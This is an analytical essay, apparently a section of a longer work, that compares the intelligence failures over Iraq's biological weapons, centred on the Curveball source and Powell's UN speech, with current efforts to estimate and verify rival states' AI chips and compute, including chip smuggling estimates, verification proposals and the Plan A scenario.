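On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council. He held up a vial of powder to show how little biological agent could kill thousands of people, as the National Security Archive recounts. His claims about biological weapons relied on the same human sources as the estimate. Powell had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him that one source was a known fabricator or that CIA officers distrusted Curveball.

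Why nobody told him is still in dispute. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, about Curveball and had raised the problem again with the director, George Tenet, the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember being warned, and Tenet denied that they had discussed the problem. The written record is less in doubt. On January 27 the CIA station in the country concerned reported that no one had been able to verify Curveball's information, and urged "the most serious consideration" before using it.

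Powell also showed drawings of the mobile laboratories. A CIA memo from December 2002 had listed several reasons to believe Curveball, including that American contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. Leitenberg, who later cowrote the history of the Soviet program, looked into this and concluded that no one had replicated the design. According to his account, which the Federation of American Scientists published, the drawings were apparently all that anyone ever prepared.

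In the spring of 2003 coalition forces captured two trailers that looked something like the drawings. In May the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency called them the strongest evidence yet that Iraq had been hiding a biological weapons program. When officials showed Curveball photographs, he said that some components resembled those he had described. This added little because his own credibility was in question.

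Engineers at the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed with their own agency's public finding on the trailers, as did the State Department's intelligence bureau and British experts. The leading alternative explanation was that the trailers made hydrogen for artillery units' weather balloons. The Survey Group later concluded that their makers had "almost certainly" built them only to produce hydrogen, and that using them to make biological weapons would be impractical. The trailers are a good example of Koblentz's point about multiuse equipment, but the ambiguity ended once engineers examined them closely.

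### What the investigators found

The Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden biological weapons, and probably its remaining bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992. It found no mobile production plants and no direct evidence of a military biological program after 1996. But it could not document that Iraq had destroyed everything. It judged that Iraq could have restarted a basic program within weeks or months, because the country still had trained scientists and some usable equipment. The cautious 1990s estimates that Iraq could resume production had been much closer to the truth than the confident 2002 estimate.

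Iraq was still hiding some things. The Survey Group found that Iraq's intelligence service had run secret laboratories around Baghdad that UN inspectors never knew about. Some of its staff had developed poisons for assassinations and tested them on prisoners, who died. No evidence linked the tests to military weapons, but they show that a state can be hiding something without having the weapons its rivals suspect.

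The WMD Commission told President George W. Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons, in a letter that the Arms Control Association quotes. It blamed poor collection, careless handling of sources and, above all, the agencies' failure to tell policymakers how thin the evidence was. It found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but its own evidence suggests that the approach of war had some influence. One witness denied that the Energy Department had faced any pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

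### Did the lesson of 1991 cause the error of 2003?

The commission thought the agencies' earlier underestimate contributed to their later overestimate. After the 1991 war, the agencies learned that they had underestimated both Iraq's nuclear and biological programs, partly because of Iraqi deception. The commission describes analysts as "burned" by the experience. They began with the reasonable assumption that Iraq was still hiding weapons, and over time came to demand proof that it was not.

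But the timing suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The analysts had known since 1995 how badly they had underestimated the biological program, yet for the next several years they wrote only that Iraq might resume production, not that it had. Their estimates began to rise sharply in 2000, with Curveball. The lesson of 1991 probably made them too ready to believe him, and once the inspectors had left, they lacked the best means of checking his story. Without a source like him, they might well have continued to overestimate the threat, but with less confidence.

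Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security policy, would look for the cause within the agencies. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), she argues that organizational and social factors, including which experts have authority and what kinds of knowledge they value, shape assessments of biological weapons, as does the difficulty of interpreting the technology. She thinks analysts who concentrate on equipment and technical feasibility pay too little attention to the people and institutions that make a program work.

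Much of the Curveball affair fits her argument. At a heated CIA meeting in December 2002, the operations officer who doubted Curveball pointed to his conduct and circumstances. His reporting had improved while he needed help to resettle and dwindled once he had it. The weapons analyst argued from the technical detail. The official who had called the meeting considered the analyst the expert on the case and sided with her. According to the operations officer, when she took her concerns higher, a superior told her that she was not qualified to judge the source.

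Koblentz's account explains why the agencies had so little good evidence, and Vogel's helps explain why they drew such strong conclusions from it. With better organization, the agencies could have kept a known fabricator's report out of the estimate and told Powell how much depended on one man. But they still would not have learned that the weapons were gone. Only a few of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy them, and the commission thought that doubts would have remained even if American intelligence had reached one of those advisers. The best estimate available in 2002 was probably still that Iraq might have biological weapons.

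## Estimating and verifying rival states' AI, 2025 to 2026

Researchers began comparing AI with biological weapons control before there was any AI agreement to verify. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international arrangements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, for lessons about AI. They conclude that the convention failed to detect the Soviet program because it lacked strong verification and relied on states' own reports, and they argue that an AI agreement would need inspections or continuous monitoring. Koblentz, whom they do not cite, would probably accept only part of this argument, because he agrees that the convention cannot detect cheating but doubts that a general treaty could give inspectors the powers they would need.

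Wasil and colleagues also write that the Soviet program came to light only when Pasechnik defected in 1989, but most American agencies had thought since 1980 that an active program was highly probable. This matters for AI because a government can be right about a rival for years and still lack evidence strong enough to act on.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws warnings about AI from nuclear arms control. He starts with the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer, the two governments settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest for outsiders to detect.

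### What outsiders can estimate

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. A week later Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Many investors had assumed that China was further behind, or that a model this good needed far more chips.

But DeepSeek had hidden little. It previewed R1 in November 2024 and published a technical report on V3, R1's base model, that December. The surprise came mostly from inattention, so it is closer to the neglect that *Nuclear Blindness* describes than to Soviet concealment.

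Much of the alarm concerned the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. As its researchers wrote, the total excluded earlier research and experiments, so it did not show what a rival would have to spend to catch up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American competitor Anthropic, argued that month that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older and that its cost was roughly in line with the industry's falling costs. He was also arguing for tighter export controls, but DeepSeek's own report supports him on the cost.

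More recent estimates of China's lag are similar. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay from the summer of 2026, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months, and its author is unsure whether the gap will grow or shrink.

The gap in chips is much wider. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. An analyst who looked at only one measure would conclude either that China was hopelessly behind, based on its domestic chips, or that it was close, based on its public models.

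Part of the explanation is that China also uses foreign chips, and nobody knows how many. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Documented cases account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of what investigators missed.

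Trade records offer another way to find smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a difference that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Like UNSCOM's method with growth media, this approach relies on a discrepancy in the paperwork and needs no insider.

China's total is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip China had obtained by any route. Its companion, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, worked backward from what it takes to train and run the country's models to estimate about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two results were nearly identical, though the writers had not shared their numbers beforehand. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than Curveball's hundred reports, which all came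 from one man. But the second writer warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

With better algorithms, a laboratory can train an equally good model on fewer chips, and neither a perfect count of its chips nor observation of its building and power supply would reveal the improvement. An analyst who judges by chips alone will therefore underrate a rival that has few chips but good researchers. DeepSeek described its methods in the V3 report, but a secret state project would not publish such a report.

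Anyone can test a public model, but it may not be the laboratory's best, since a company can use a new model internally before releasing it. Comparing public models therefore understates the American lead if Chinese companies hold back less than American ones, and overstates it if they hold back more.

Companies know more about their own models, but they have reasons to distort what they say. A company might exaggerate its lead to investors and its rivals' progress to Congress. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) argues that nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is winning, so the numbers come from people who profit from them. Anthropic, for example, says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence. That agrees with the other evidence, but the claim that China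 is close also strengthens the case for the export controls Anthropic supports.

### How verification might work

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement begin with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because advanced AI requires it.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than hunting for secret data centers. The chip supply chain is narrow, whereas a hidden data center may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start immediately if they were willing to let inspectors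 in. For exports alone, Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that the United States could put in place in about a year.

Once inspectors know where chips are, they can use compute accounting to check what the chips are doing. A data center logs its work, a verifier reruns some of it to check the log, and both sides see how many chip-hours remain unexplained. For example, a site with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified jobs account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are far too few to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run, which took about 2.8 million. But 14 such sites would have enough between them if they could work together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers, and they are interested in limiting how fast data can move between groups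 of chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three are technical:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use

The other layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which all depend on people. Each layer would cover the declared data centers and help detect undeclared ones, so a cheat would have to get past all six.

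Baker and colleagues think governments could use the personnel-based verification layers with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. States could probably circumvent the technical layers until engineers have done much more research and testing. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of the mechanisms they describe to need years of development, but point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

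If the technical layers work, they would make it easier to check compliance without exposing secrets, a problem that biological inspectors never solved. Baker and colleagues want devices that could confirm what a data center had done without showing the verifier its models, data or code. Inspectors at a drug company have to look at the equipment, and American fears for commercial secrets helped to defeat the Biological Weapons Convention protocol in 2001. Both sides would have to trust the devices, though, and either could suspect the other of tampering with them.

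These methods may not work for some uses of AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI inside mobile devices such as weapons. Few militaries would let a rival examine such devices.

### Plan A and the hidden chips

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives numerical estimates of how much a party could hide by cheating on a proposed US-Chinese agreement called Plan A. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under it, governments would delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040 and make all AI research public.

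The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move almost all of them to data centers that both could audit. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some text to the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most existing chips are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and that investigators could trace the rest through chip companies' sales records. The auditing technology would take one or two years to get ready.

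The table gives the main estimates. The odds come from a comment that a member of the team left under Mowshowitz (2026), *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long survey of objections.

| Estimate | Figure | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that the two countries could locate | 98.5% | Both cooperate, and sales records are usable |
| Compute that China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence | 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's (80% interval) | China starts a year before the deal, and both sides carry out their plans competently |
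| Median size of the covert project | About 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Nobody has yet detected it |
| Chance that it surpasses top human experts, undetected, before 2040 | About 10% | The rest of Plan A goes into effect |
| Chance that the deal collapses or badly degrades by then | About 50% | The rest of Plan A goes into effect |

Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit, whereas the project's range is a share of the world's compute. If China owned 10% of the world's compute, hiding 1% of the world's total would mean hiding 10% of its own.

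The median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is small in the scenario, where the world has about 200 million by the start of 2029, though it seems very large next to today's estimates for China. The project expects a covert effort to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and Alexander reports that such an effort would need more than a decade to become decisive.

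That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. A project with a thirtieth of the leaders' compute could then match their results about three years later, because three cubed is 27. Plan A therefore tries to slow algorithmic progress and gets most of its growth from adding monitored chips. But it also makes research public, so a covert project could read about any breakthrough.

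One critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's launch post thinks researchers will probably find, and publish, a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Counting chips would then be of little use. Members of the project reply that sudden leaps of this kind, at a much smaller scale than the leading laboratories work at, have been rare. The record so far supports them, but it comes from a period when the leading researchers had plenty of chips and less reason to look for methods that need few.

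Current experience also suggests caution about the 98.5%. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly the size of the median covert project. That many chips would be a much smaller share of the world's total in 2029, and joint controls should make smuggling harder. But those controls would have to work much better than the present ones, and records of past sales will not improve with time.

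Others doubt that the agreement would happen or last. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the plan itself puts its chance of occurring at only 3–15%. He thinks a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. That is a fair objection to the scenario, but it does not show that the estimates of hidden chips are wrong.

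The objection most relevant to intelligence concerns what would count as a violation. Plan A relies partly on each side's ability to destroy the other's AI data centers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are in the air. A dangerous AI project would give no such signal, and governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. Expert judgment can be badly wrong even when most experts agree, as it was in the 2002 assessments of Iraq's weapons.

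### How far the biological comparison holds

AI equipment is at least as multiuse as biotechnology. The same chips can train a customer-service model or a military one, and sometimes one model can do both jobs. UNSCOM could treat Iraq's large purchases of growth media as evidence of a weapons program because hospitals need so little of it. Civilian demand for AI chips has no comparable ceiling, so a large purchase is weak evidence of military use.

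But this matters less if an agreement limits the amount of computing rather than its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention allows a state to grow anthrax for a vaccine but not for a weapon, so inspectors have to judge why the state is growing it. A cap on the size of training runs would apply whatever the purpose of the run. It would be hard to keep the cap at the right level, though, because a limit that stops a dangerous model this year may not stop an equally dangerous one next year.

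Large AI projects are also easier to detect than biological weapons programs. A state can grow a stock of bacteria from a small sample in ordinary equipment, but it has to obtain every AI chip, and only a few factories can make advanced ones. Large data centers also use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Detection gets harder as methods improve, because a state can then get the same results with fewer chips and less power. It also gets harder once training is finished, since a trained model is a file that people can copy, although running it widely still takes many chips.

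A covert AI project would also be much harder to hide in a budget than a biological program. Even at a hypothetical $10,000 for each H100-equivalent, the median covert project in Plan A would need $15 billion worth of chips, about 100 times the American estimate of what Iraq's whole biological program cost. Biological programs depend on practical knowledge that is hard to pass on. AI probably does too, but much of the knowledge it requires is already in published papers and code.

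For now, the motives for secrecy in AI differ from those in biological weapons programs. No treaty forbids AI, and although companies guard their methods and models, they advertise what their products can do to attract customers. An agreement to restrict AI would give states a stronger motive to hide their work. Scher and Thiergart expect that without restrictions, large training runs would take place in a few big data centers, but that violations of a ban would probably be covert and spread out. Analysts should therefore not assume that a covert AI project would be as visible as the commercial data centers they study today.

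A rival's intentions are no easier to judge in AI than in biology. In March 2025 the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted a general-purpose technology that would improve many industries and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Both judgments may be right, but neither shows what Chinese leaders would do if one of their companies came close to building general intelligence. Plans can change faster than outsiders learn of them, as Iraq's did in 1990.

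Koblentz thinks biological intelligence depends most on insiders. Proposals for verifying AI depend on them less, because inspectors could learn a good deal from chips and power meters. But whistleblowers and spies might provide the first lead on undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblower programs depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet case is discouraging, since Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and operated for 16 years before Pasechnik defected.

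An AI insider's story might be easier to check. If someone reported a secret data center, investigators could look for the electricity it used and for gaps in chip sales records. Finding the data center would not confirm the rest of the story, though. Satellite images showed that Curveball's buildings existed but not what happened inside them, and images of a data center would not show which models its owners were training.
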